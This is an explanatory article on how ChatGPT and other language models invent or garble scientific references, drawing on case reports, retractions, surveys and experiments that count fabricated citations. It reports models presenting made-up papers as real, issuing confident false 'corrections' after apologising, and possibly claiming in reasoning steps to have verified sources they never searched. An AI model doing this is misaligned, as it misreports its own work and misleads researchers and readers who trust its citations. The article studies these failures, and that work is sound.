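# False claims and invented references in scientific text written by ChatGPT and other language models, and what a model knows of its own sources

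## What a language model does when it writes a literature review

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced such programs to the general public. Scientists and students soon asked it for literature reviews, which summarize what earlier studies found and cite a published work for most sentences. The drafts usually read well, but some of their statements are false, and some of their references point to papers that do not exist or to real papers that do not support the sentence.

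Researchers call this hallucination, though the term is disputed. Here it means a statement or reference that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in the model's training data or in the documents supplied to it. Researchers differ on which half of that definition counts. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for text with little or no grounding in the training data, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A model that repeats the myth is hallucinating under the second definition but not the first, because the claim is false but has a basis in the training data.

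### From tokens to a reference

A model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that can be as short as one character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Unusual surnames tend to split in the same way, so a model often assembles an author's name from parts.

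At each step the model turns all the text so far into a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_m \mid x_0)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

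where $x_0$ is the starting text and each later $x_i$ is one token. In the simplest version of this loop, the one that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates, the software always takes the most probable token. Chat products let some randomness in. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which "right", "around" and "back" all complete sensibly. The same request can therefore bring different prose on a second try, and different references too.

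The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that training. The training software works through a very large body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.7 for 50%. The software shifts the weights slightly to reduce this penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

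The penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true or which document the token came from. A sentence that many documents repeat therefore becomes probable whether it is correct or mistaken. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state after training from its weights alone. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of the training text, only weights that reflect patterns in it. A model can still reproduce training text word for word. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this memorisation and discusses how one might recognise it.

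After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the usual order. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good answers that people wrote. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. Developers use the second model's scores to guide further changes to the first model's weights. For mathematics and computer code, developers can reward correct answers directly because a program can check the result.

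The later stages of training once used very little computing power. Türkoğlu cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 60 for the reward stage of the assistant OpenAI built from it. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) Developers have since drawn more of their improvements from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. What a model learns from the rewards depends on what the judge checks, so a rater who does not look up the references in a draft can reward only how they look.

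ChatGPT is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other parts. A system with web access can fetch documents and place them in the model's input before the model writes, which is called retrieval. Without retrieval or documents from the user, the model has to generate references from its weights. This also applies to reasoning models, because the intermediate steps they write before the answer are model output too, and OpenAI counts them as output tokens even when the user never sees them. If those steps include a remark such as "I have verified this paper" and the system ran no search, the model generated the remark in the same way as the rest of its text.

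Take this sentence and reference:

> Afternoon naps of about thirty minutes improve word recall in adults over seventy.
>
> Tarrow, J. and Obuya, M. 2016. Afternoon napping and word recall in older adults. *Journal of Sleep and Memory Studies* 12: 201–214.

Both are invented for illustration, including the authors and the journal. A model without search would write them in one run, without looking anything up in a catalogue. In scientific prose, a reference often follows a claim, so the model gives high probabilities to tokens that begin surnames. A year follows the surnames, and several years may be almost equally probable. The title echoes the claim because the titles of cited papers usually do, and the second page number is higher than the first because in training text it nearly always is.

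The same procedure can produce a correct reference. When thousands of documents cite a famous paper in nearly the same words, the most probable sequence of tokens is likely to be the correct one. When only two or three documents cite a paper, the general pattern of references may influence the output more than whatever the model learned about that paper, and the model still fills in every field.

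Kalai and colleagues, who prove lower bounds on error rates, think errors arise because training fits the model to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They do not blame generating text one word at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Three questions about a cited sentence

We can ask of a citation whether the work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim came from it. Any of the following could be true of the two lines about naps, and they would look the same on the page.

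| What lies behind the two lines | Does the work exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the claim come from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote such a paper | No | No | No |
| Tarrow and Obuya wrote it, but in 2013 and for another journal | Yes, with wrong details | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The paper is real, but its subjects were students in their twenties | Yes | No | Perhaps, in garbled form |
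| The paper reports the finding, but the model learned the claim from newspaper articles | Yes | Yes | No |
| The paper reports the finding, and the model wrote the sentence because of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether the cited paper exists. Naps might well improve recall in old age even though nobody wrote the paper cited for it, and later work might have overturned a claim that a real paper supports.

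A reference is fabricated if the cited work does not exist, and erroneous if the work is real but details such as the authors, year, journal or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article) are wrong. Whether a work exists is the easiest of the three questions to settle. Titles are fixed strings of words and publishers want people to find them, so Agrawal and colleagues treat an exact-match web search as a reasonable test. How a reference looks doesn't show whether the work exists. One of the fabricated references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) is to an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" on avatars in virtual environments. It has a real engineering journal, volume, issue and page range, but the volume contains no such article.

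The line between a fabricated reference and an erroneous one is not always clear. If the title is real but every author is invented, a reader can still find the paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from error. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, which can include both a real paper with a false author list and a paper that never existed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) is stricter, counting a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of the details were verifiably fabricated. A missing author or venue did not count against a reference. A percentage of "hallucinated references" therefore means little without the rule used to count them.

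A citation is unsupported when the cited work is real but does not say what the sentence claims. Worledge and colleagues call a source that backs up a statement a corroborative attribution. They describe a test from earlier work, which is to put "According to" and the source in front of the statement and ask whether the result is true. For example, "According to Tarrow and Obuya, afternoon naps of about thirty minutes improve word recall in adults over seventy" would fail if the naps in the study lasted two hours. It would also fail if the paper reported only that people who nap remember more words, since the nappers may have been healthier to begin with. A title search won't catch either fault, so someone has to read the paper.

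Source attribution means naming the document from which a statement was learned or taken. Worledge and colleagues use the term "contributive attribution" for the version that identifies which training documents had a large influence on an output. Those documents may not corroborate the output's claims, and a source that does corroborate them need not have been in the training data. Asking the model which documents it drew on does not settle the question, because its reply is also generated text.

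If a reader only wants to check the claim about naps, it matters little whether the model got it from the cited paper, as long as the paper supports it. The origin matters more to someone tracing how an error got into the text, or deciding who deserves credit or blame for it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that it also matters for trust, because readers take a citation as a sign that the system worked from the document.

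Their paper concerns systems that retrieve documents before answering, where a statement can come from either a retrieved document or the model's weights. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night-life. The model may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite the first document because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, but a reader cannot tell from the answer whether the model relied on the document, because the output would be the same either way. If the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong.

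### What "confident" can mean

People often describe false references as confident, and the word covers at least three different things.

The most visible sign of a model's confidence is its tone, and usually the reader has nothing else to judge by. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "linguistic assertiveness" for the difference between phrases like "it is certain that" and "there is a possibility that". In a literature review, tone also depends on genre, since reviews mostly state findings flatly. References leave even less room for doubt, because there is no customary way to mark a volume number as tentative.

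A model can also state a confidence if the user asks for one. In an example from Lin and colleagues' *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 answers a subtraction problem and adds "61%" or "Medium". As *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens, which the model generates in the same way as the answer. Researchers have to test whether the number matches how often the model is right.

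The model also computes a probability internally, though many products do not show it to users. It measures how likely the words are, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has only been pretrained will give "heads" a probability that reflects how often people write the word in such a context. A model whose training rewards correct predictions should put nearly all its probability on "heads", because that is the best single guess. Neither probability has to be close to 60%. The paper concludes that the sound way to get a probability about the world is to have the model report it in its output. That stated confidence still needs to be tested.

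Another problem is that answers with the same meaning, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", split the probability between them. Researchers can avoid this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. The problem is smaller for references than for claims, because a paper's title has only one correct wording. But references have a separate problem, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the model has written "Journal of Sleep and Memory", "Studies" may be a very probable next token whether or not the journal exists.

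Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 references and 80 of them exist, its confidence is calibrated for that list. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word more broadly, applying it also to the match between a model's tone and its internal certainty. Zhang and colleagues use it only for comparisons with correctness, which is its meaning here.

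If a model lists 100 references with 80% confidence in each, and 80 are real, its confidence is well calibrated, but a reader still can't tell which 20 to throw out. That requires discrimination, which is how well the scores rank real references above fabricated ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Identical scores have no discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows more generally that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, even though right and wrong answers get the same score.

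## Case reports and surveys of authors

### Asking ChatGPT for references

Some of the earliest evidence of false references came from doctors who asked ChatGPT about their own research and looked up the sources it cited. *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023) describes two such tests. The medical journal *Cureus* had called for case reports written with ChatGPT's help, and the two physicians were already working on the subjects of both tests.

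They first asked for a short paragraph on how homocysteine, an amino acid that builds up in some inherited disorders, causes osteoporosis. ChatGPT correctly said that homocysteine inhibits the cells that build bone and overstimulates the cells that break it down. It also said that homocysteine interferes with a chemical step in which vitamin K modifies osteocalcin, a protein in bone. That step is real, and its failure links a lack of vitamin K to osteoporosis. Homocysteine can reduce the amount of osteocalcin the body makes, but it is not involved in the vitamin K step. A reader who checked only whether vitamin K and osteocalcin matter to bone could have missed the error.

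Alkaissi and McFarlane then asked for references. ChatGPT supplied five from the early 2000s, and none of the titles existed. Each had a PMID, its identifying number in the medical database PubMed, but every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. One reference, to an article on homocysteine and bone metabolism by "Kallajoki M, et al.", had the PMID of a paper on titanium staples in urological surgery. The invented article and the real one were both dated October 2002. PMIDs rise roughly with time, so the model may have produced a number typical of references from that year, though a single match could be chance.

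When asked for references from the last ten years, ChatGPT returned the same list with different publication years, and the new PMIDs again belonged to other papers. A real paper's publication year is fixed, so the model was filling in the year, like the other details, to fit the request.

The other test concerned late-onset Pompe disease, a rare metabolic disorder. Liver problems occasionally occur in the more severe infantile form, but Alkaissi and McFarlane knew of no published report of them in the late-onset form. ChatGPT still wrote an essay about liver problems in late-onset disease. The two researchers had chosen the question because their unpublished data hinted at a link, so the essay may turn out to be right. If so, it would be a hallucination by Agrawal and colleagues' definition, which covers text with no basis in the training data, but not by Kalai and colleagues', which requires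 the text to be false.

ChatGPT did better when the doctors supplied the material. It could turn their notes on each paper into connected prose. It failed to spot repeated PMIDs in a long draft, but a short program it wrote found all of them.

*ChatGPT* (Emsley, 2023), an editorial by the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, describes a longer exchange. Emsley was planning a study of brain changes associated with antipsychotic drugs, and first asked for advice on methods. The answers were sensible if rather predictable. He then asked which brain regions would be of particular interest. ChatGPT suggested the thalamus, which he had not expected, so he asked for supporting literature. He received five references, some of them attributed to established researchers in reputable journals. He writes that this raised his enthusiasm considerably.

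The first reference was to a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. He could not find three of the other four by author, title or journal, and the DOIs led to unrelated publications. He then asked about studies he knew well, including his own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. This worried him more than the missing papers, because a false account of a real paper is much harder to notice.

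Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references. It apologised and gave him a "correct" one, which was also wrong, and so was the third attempt.

A model without search has no sources to go back to, so it could not have found the mistake by checking them before it apologised. Emsley's complaint had become part of the text that the model was continuing, and in the conversations people write, an apology and a correction often follow a complaint. The model might have apologised just as readily for a correct reference. Emsley didn't test this, so the apology is not evidence that the model knew anything about where the reference came from. Anyone who asks for a correction also assumes that the paper exists. If it doesn't, the only right answer is to withdraw the reference.

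Emsley finished by asking ChatGPT for an editorial on the use of ChatGPT in research. He had to ask several times before it put the references into the text, and the reference list was then incomplete. He detected "a decided reluctance", perhaps left over from the earlier argument. ChatGPT's repeated apologies are no better evidence of reluctance than they are of knowledge. One of the six references in the editorial was fictitious.

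### References that reached print

Emsley had asked for literature. Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at the Columbia School of Nursing, was using an AI app to polish one of his own papers when it inserted a false citation. As he recounts in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years and was "mortified". He went on to lead the audit behind Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. (Retraction Watch is a website that tracks withdrawn research.)

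Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, describes a March 2024 article on wildlife disease policy whose lead author had used ChatGPT to format and "update" the references without telling the co-authors. The original list, from the lead author's master's thesis, was accurate, but the new one contained several papers that did not exist, including one dated 2026. Fiorillo's account is second-hand, and he is not always careful with his sources. His abstract says that only 7% of AI-generated medical articles contain accurate references, but the study he cites found that 7% of the references were accurate.

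Publishers have continued to withdraw work over invented references since the 2023 version of ChatGPT was replaced. In 2025 Springer Nature retracted *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, an introductory textbook, after Retraction Watch reported on its references. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025), the publisher could not verify the source of 25 of the 46 references. Several researchers confirmed that they had never written the works attributed to them, according to Fiorillo. The book's author did not admit to using AI.

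Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference* describes a letter in *Intensive Care Medicine* with 15 references. The website could find only five of them. One of the ten it could not find cited an article in *Intensive Care Medicine* itself, so the journal could have found the problem by checking its own archive. The editor-in-chief later retracted the letter.

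The authors in these cases range from a high school student to journal editors. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the student's paper in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the journal found that he had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references. The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by two of its editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial when the authors' explanations did not resolve its concerns.

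A faulty reference list does not prove that anyone used AI. An anonymous complaint alleged that a professor's recent book contained hallucinated references. The professor denied that they were fabricated and attributed the errors to ordinary editing mistakes. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

### Hallucination, fabrication or confabulation

Emsley's title continues "these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications". He argues that a hallucination is a false perception, and that a program that invents a paper has not perceived anything. The metaphor also distorted ChatGPT's answer when Alkaissi and McFarlane asked it to define artificial hallucination. The answer described machines generating "seemingly realistic sensory experiences" and said that this was uncommon in chatbots, because they usually respond from pre-programmed rules.

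Emsley prefers the terms "fabrication" and "falsification", which he took from research misconduct. The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the research is not accurately represented. Both terms fit the answers he received, since some of the papers did not exist and others were misreported. But the terms also suggest that someone is to blame, and Emsley concedes that "confabulation" would be a better description if we assume there was no malicious intent.

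The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry and neurology. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains it as the production of false memories to fill gaps, usually by people with severe memory impairment who believe what they are saying, so the term does not imply lying. *Black Box Warning*, an article for infectious disease specialists, prefers it partly because clinicians will recognise it, and objects that "hallucination" is anthropomorphic. But "confabulation" is anthropomorphic too, because it implies a memory that once recorded its sources and then failed. Nothing in pretraining requires such a record. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that choosing between such terms is worth the effort because a new metaphor can lead to new ways of understanding the technology.

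Some computer scientists use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, unrelated to intent. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A common misconception that the model repeats every time is a different kind of error with a different cause. We can't tell whether the claim about homocysteine and vitamin K was a confabulation in this sense, because Alkaissi and McFarlane do not report asking the same question repeatedly.

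These words don't establish who is responsible when a false reference appears in print. A reference can be fabricated, meaning that no such work exists, without anyone having meant to deceive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabrication" in this way and treats the intentions of the people who pass the output on as a separate matter. Fiorillo is stricter and considers it misconduct to put fabricated references into a paper. He rejects the defence of honest mistake because the problem is now so foreseeable. A scientist who published a faulty analysis could not simply blame the software either. Yet he also says that researchers are only beginning to discuss whether a failure to verify counts as negligence or misconduct.

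In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 94 researchers who bears primary responsibility for the accuracy of citations. Eighty-six chose authors, and only two chose the developers of AI tools.

### How many researchers check

It is hard to say how many authors meet that responsibility. The largest survey here with a known response rate is already old. In July 2023, Ng, Maduranayagam and colleagues (2024) emailed 61,560 authors of medical papers for *Attitudes and perceptions of medical researchers towards the use of artificial intelligence*, and 2,452 (4.0%) responded. Of the 2,125 who answered the question, 945 had used a chatbot in their research. Among 893 who reported how often they used one to search or review literature, 595 did so at least rarely, including 118 who did so often or always. Because 96% of the invited authors did not respond, these shares may be more representative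 of people who like answering questions about chatbots than of medical researchers in general.

Springer Nature published a more recent survey in December 2025. The Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature* puts the sample at 3,825 researchers. The publisher's *Researchers’ Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (2025) reports that about 23% used AI tools to find scientific content, while 65% used specialist search engines such as Google Scholar.

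Three recent surveys asked about checking AI output, but none has a known response rate, because the organisers used open links or let people forward the invitation. Their results differ widely. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* (Linardon, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 158 eating disorder researchers in June 2025. Of the 110 who used generative AI, 27 used it to help format citations or references. Sixty-nine said they always took steps to verify its output, and another 33 said they often did.

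*The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan, recruited through social media in May 2026. Only five reported verifying nearly all AI output before using it, and 221 (59%) said they usually did not verify it. Four in ten had never heard that AI can invent references.

The two samples differ in training and country, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. Almost anyone can claim to have taken "steps to verify" something, which is much easier than verifying nearly everything. The option that 221 people chose in Pakistan also combined two statements: that they used AI mainly to save time and effort, and that they usually did not verify its output. Some may have chosen it for the first half. In the same survey, 350 of the 373 said they had encountered AI-generated information that proved false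 when checked. At least 198 people must have given both answers, so many of those who said they usually don't check have evidently checked at least once.

Sajjad and colleagues also asked what people would do if they found one fabricated reference in a text written by AI. More than half (202) said they would delete it and keep using the rest. The list in Alkaissi and McFarlane's test contained five invented papers, so deleting one would have left four.

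In the third survey, Xu and colleagues emailed 300 researchers and posted a link on social media. Of 75 AI users, 13 admitted citing papers that an AI tool had suggested without reading them. Thirty-nine of 94 respondents paste in reference details without checking them, but most respondents got those details from Google Scholar, so this result is not really about chatbots. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. The true figures may be worse, because people tend to overstate their diligence. Xu and colleagues suspect this of their own respondents, 87% of whom claimed to verify references.

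Case reports establish that ChatGPT invented references and that some of these survived peer review. They also show that invented references can arise when an author asks ChatGPT to find sources, update an old reference list, or polish a finished paper. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody reports correct references or false ones that no reader has checked. Fiorillo describes a reviewer who spotted a false reference because it named her as the author. Her review led one journal to reject the paper, but another published it months later with few changes. Measuring a rate requires fixing the requests in advance and checking every reference the model returns.

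## Experiments that count false references in generated reviews

In most of these experiments, researchers write a standard prompt, open a new chat for each topic so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and collect every reference the model produces. They then search for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed and similar databases, and classify each reference as correct, erroneous or fabricated.

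Fabrication is the hardest of the three to establish, because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) therefore browsed the journal volume and issue named in each suspect reference and confirmed that the article was not there. They accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, so an article that ChatGPT had placed in the wrong journal counted as real, with an error.

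Error rates usually leave out the fabricated references. If 18% of references are fabricated and 24% of the real ones contain errors, about 38% of all references are fabricated or contain errors. Adding the two rates would give 42%, which is too high because the 24% applies only to the 82% of references that are real, and so adds about 20 percentage points.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers for a general audience. The prompt asked for at least three references with their PubMed numbers. Of the 115 references, 54 were fabricated, 53 were real but had wrong details, and eight were correct. More than 90% had the wrong PubMed number. The researchers think accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for PubMed numbers,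 since a single wrong digit made a reference inaccurate even when a reader could easily have found the paper by its title.

Walters and Wilder ran their test in the same month, April 2023, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their 42 topics were typical of first-year college essays, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for about 2,000 words on each, with at least five scholarly sources. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414, so GPT-4 also fabricated fewer in total. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had errors, mostly in years, volumes and page numbers.

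GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the articles and 70% of the book chapters, though it cited only 23 chapters. Nearly all the fabricated articles were attributed to real journals. Every cited work, real or not, was at least broadly relevant to its topic, so a reader could not have identified the false ones by their relevance. One GPT-3.5 reply included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources. Five of the 84 "literature reviews" were written as empirical studies with invented methods and results.

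Walters and Wilder collected six earlier studies, including the one by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in which between 17% and 94% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. The 94% figure came from a geography study with only 18 references. Across the six studies combined, 51% of the 732 references were fabricated.

### GPT-4o on three mental disorders

Two years later, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They chose major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) because the three differ in public awareness and amount of research. For each disorder, they asked for one general review and one on digital treatments, each with at least 20 references.

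The six reviews contained 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real references, 64 (45.4%) had errors and 77 were correct in every detail. The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives 77 as the number with errors, and its abstract states that nearly two-thirds of all references were fabricated or inaccurate. The actual share is 99 of 176, or 56%.

GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so a working DOI did not prove that a reference was real.

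The rate of fabrication was 6% for depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). To see what such rates mean in practice, consider a literature review with 40 references:

| Test | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, medicine (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, essay topics (Walters and Wilder) | 22 | 8 | 10 |
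| GPT-4, essay topics (Walters and Wilder) | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, all six reviews (Linardon and colleagues) | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, depression only | 2 | 14 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, body dysmorphic disorder only | 12 | 20 | 8 |

If GPT-4o fabricated each reference independently at the rate for depression, about one in eleven lists of 40 references would contain no fabricated ones. Fabricated references probably cluster in some lists, so the true share of lists without any may be higher, and the remaining lists would then contain more on average.

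The two studies counted different errors, so the higher figure for GPT-4o in the table does not show that it made more errors than GPT-4. Linardon and colleagues included wrong DOIs, the most common error they found, while Walters and Wilder did not. The topics also differed. Linardon and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fabrication had declined since the earlier models, and warned that such comparisons are limited.

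The task can affect the rate of false references as much as the model does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers across many disciplines. Only 40–50% of those references existed, compared with 80% in the six reviews on mental disorders, possibly because a model writing its own review can keep to papers it can recall accurately, while one supplying references for somebody else's paper has less choice of what to cite.

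### Ten models and two thresholds

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used software to look up the references, which allowed a much larger test. Ten models from six developers answered prompts on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and another for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Both told the model to list at least eight papers and cite only those it was confident existed. The replies contained 69,557 references. The share that the software could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

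Many of the unconfirmed references, which Naser calls hallucinated, are probably real. The software compared each reference with records in three databases and gave it up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The strict threshold for confirmation was 80 points. The title points depend on what fraction of all the different words in the two titles appear in both. Suppose a real title has twelve different words and the model omits a subtitle containing six of them. The titles share six of the twelve words, which earns 30 points. Even with the right authors and year, the reference scores only 70 and is counted as hallucinated.

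Of the references below 80 points, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range Naser labels "probable real". As a check, GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of these and classified 71 as genuine. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles. The 6% that scored below 30 resembled nothing in the databases.

Naser concludes that the models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. This is a fair reading of the "probable real" band but a doubtful one for references that score lower. An invented title made of a field's usual words will share several of them with some real title. "Afternoon napping and word recall in older adults", the invented title from the example about naps, could easily score as a corrupted version of a real one.

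Counting every reference that scores 65 points or more as real lowers the overall unconfirmed share from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models to 9.3%–23.8%. The 17.4% figure is probably closer to the share of references that do not exist. In the web check, 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated turned out to be real, and 4 of 75 classed as "probable" could not be confirmed. After weighting by group size, these errors nearly cancel, and the estimate stays at about 17%. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and the checker was itself a language model.

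The choice of threshold also changes how much difference the size and age of a model seem to make:

| Pair of models | Unconfirmed, strict threshold | Unconfirmed, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano to the larger GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout to the larger Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini to the newer GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
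| Haiku 3.5 to the newer Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |

The larger model did better in both size comparisons, whichever threshold we use. The newer model did better in one family and worse in the other. Much of GPT-5-mini's apparent improvement over GPT-4o-mini disappears at the looser threshold, because many of GPT-4o-mini's references fell in the "probable" band.

Naser reports that 74.1% of references were unconfirmed when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for influential work. The overall rate was 41.7%, which is lower than both, so the total must include something besides these two groups.

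The paper's appendix describes another part of the experiment that may explain the discrepancy. The models received a list of candidate papers and had to pick the five most relevant. A model that only has to copy a reference from a list should rarely get it wrong. If the total includes these copied references and nearly all of them were correct, they would need to make up about a third of it to bring the average down to 41.7%. This is an inference, since Naser does not explain the discrepancy, but the released dataset should make it possible to test.

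If the inference is right, the headline rates understate how often models produce unconfirmed references from memory. At the looser threshold, removing the copied references would raise the unconfirmed share from 17.4% to about 27%. GPT-5-mini's first place would also be in doubt. If half the prompts that asked for references came with a list, each model could have copied about 3,000 references. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 in all, fewer than half as many as most of the other models, so most of its references could have been copies.

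In a control condition, Naser told the models not to cite any papers, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal reference. Naser takes this as evidence that fabrication is a response to the prompt and not an intrinsic tendency. But the result shows only that the models can follow the instruction, not whether they would add references to an ordinary answer when given no instruction about them.

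### Familiar topics and recent papers

Linardon and colleagues expected GPT-4o to do worse on the less familiar disorders because its training data would contain less about them. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The rates of fabrication fit that explanation, but this experiment alone is weaker evidence than its significance tests suggest, because GPT-4o wrote only two reviews per disorder and the tests treat the references as independent. The references in one review come from a single run of the model, so their errors may be correlated.

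The difference between general and specialised reviews was less consistent. For binge eating disorder, the model fabricated 46% of references in the specialised review and 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fabricated 24% in the specialised review and 32% in the general one. Each percentage comes from a single review, so another run could change either result.

Larger experiments support the broader idea that models do better where their training data represents the literature well. In Naser's test, 26.6% of references were unconfirmed in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser points out that AI researchers publish much of their work in open preprints, conference proceedings and blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The strict threshold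 affects these figures too, and nobody measured how much of each field's literature the models had seen.

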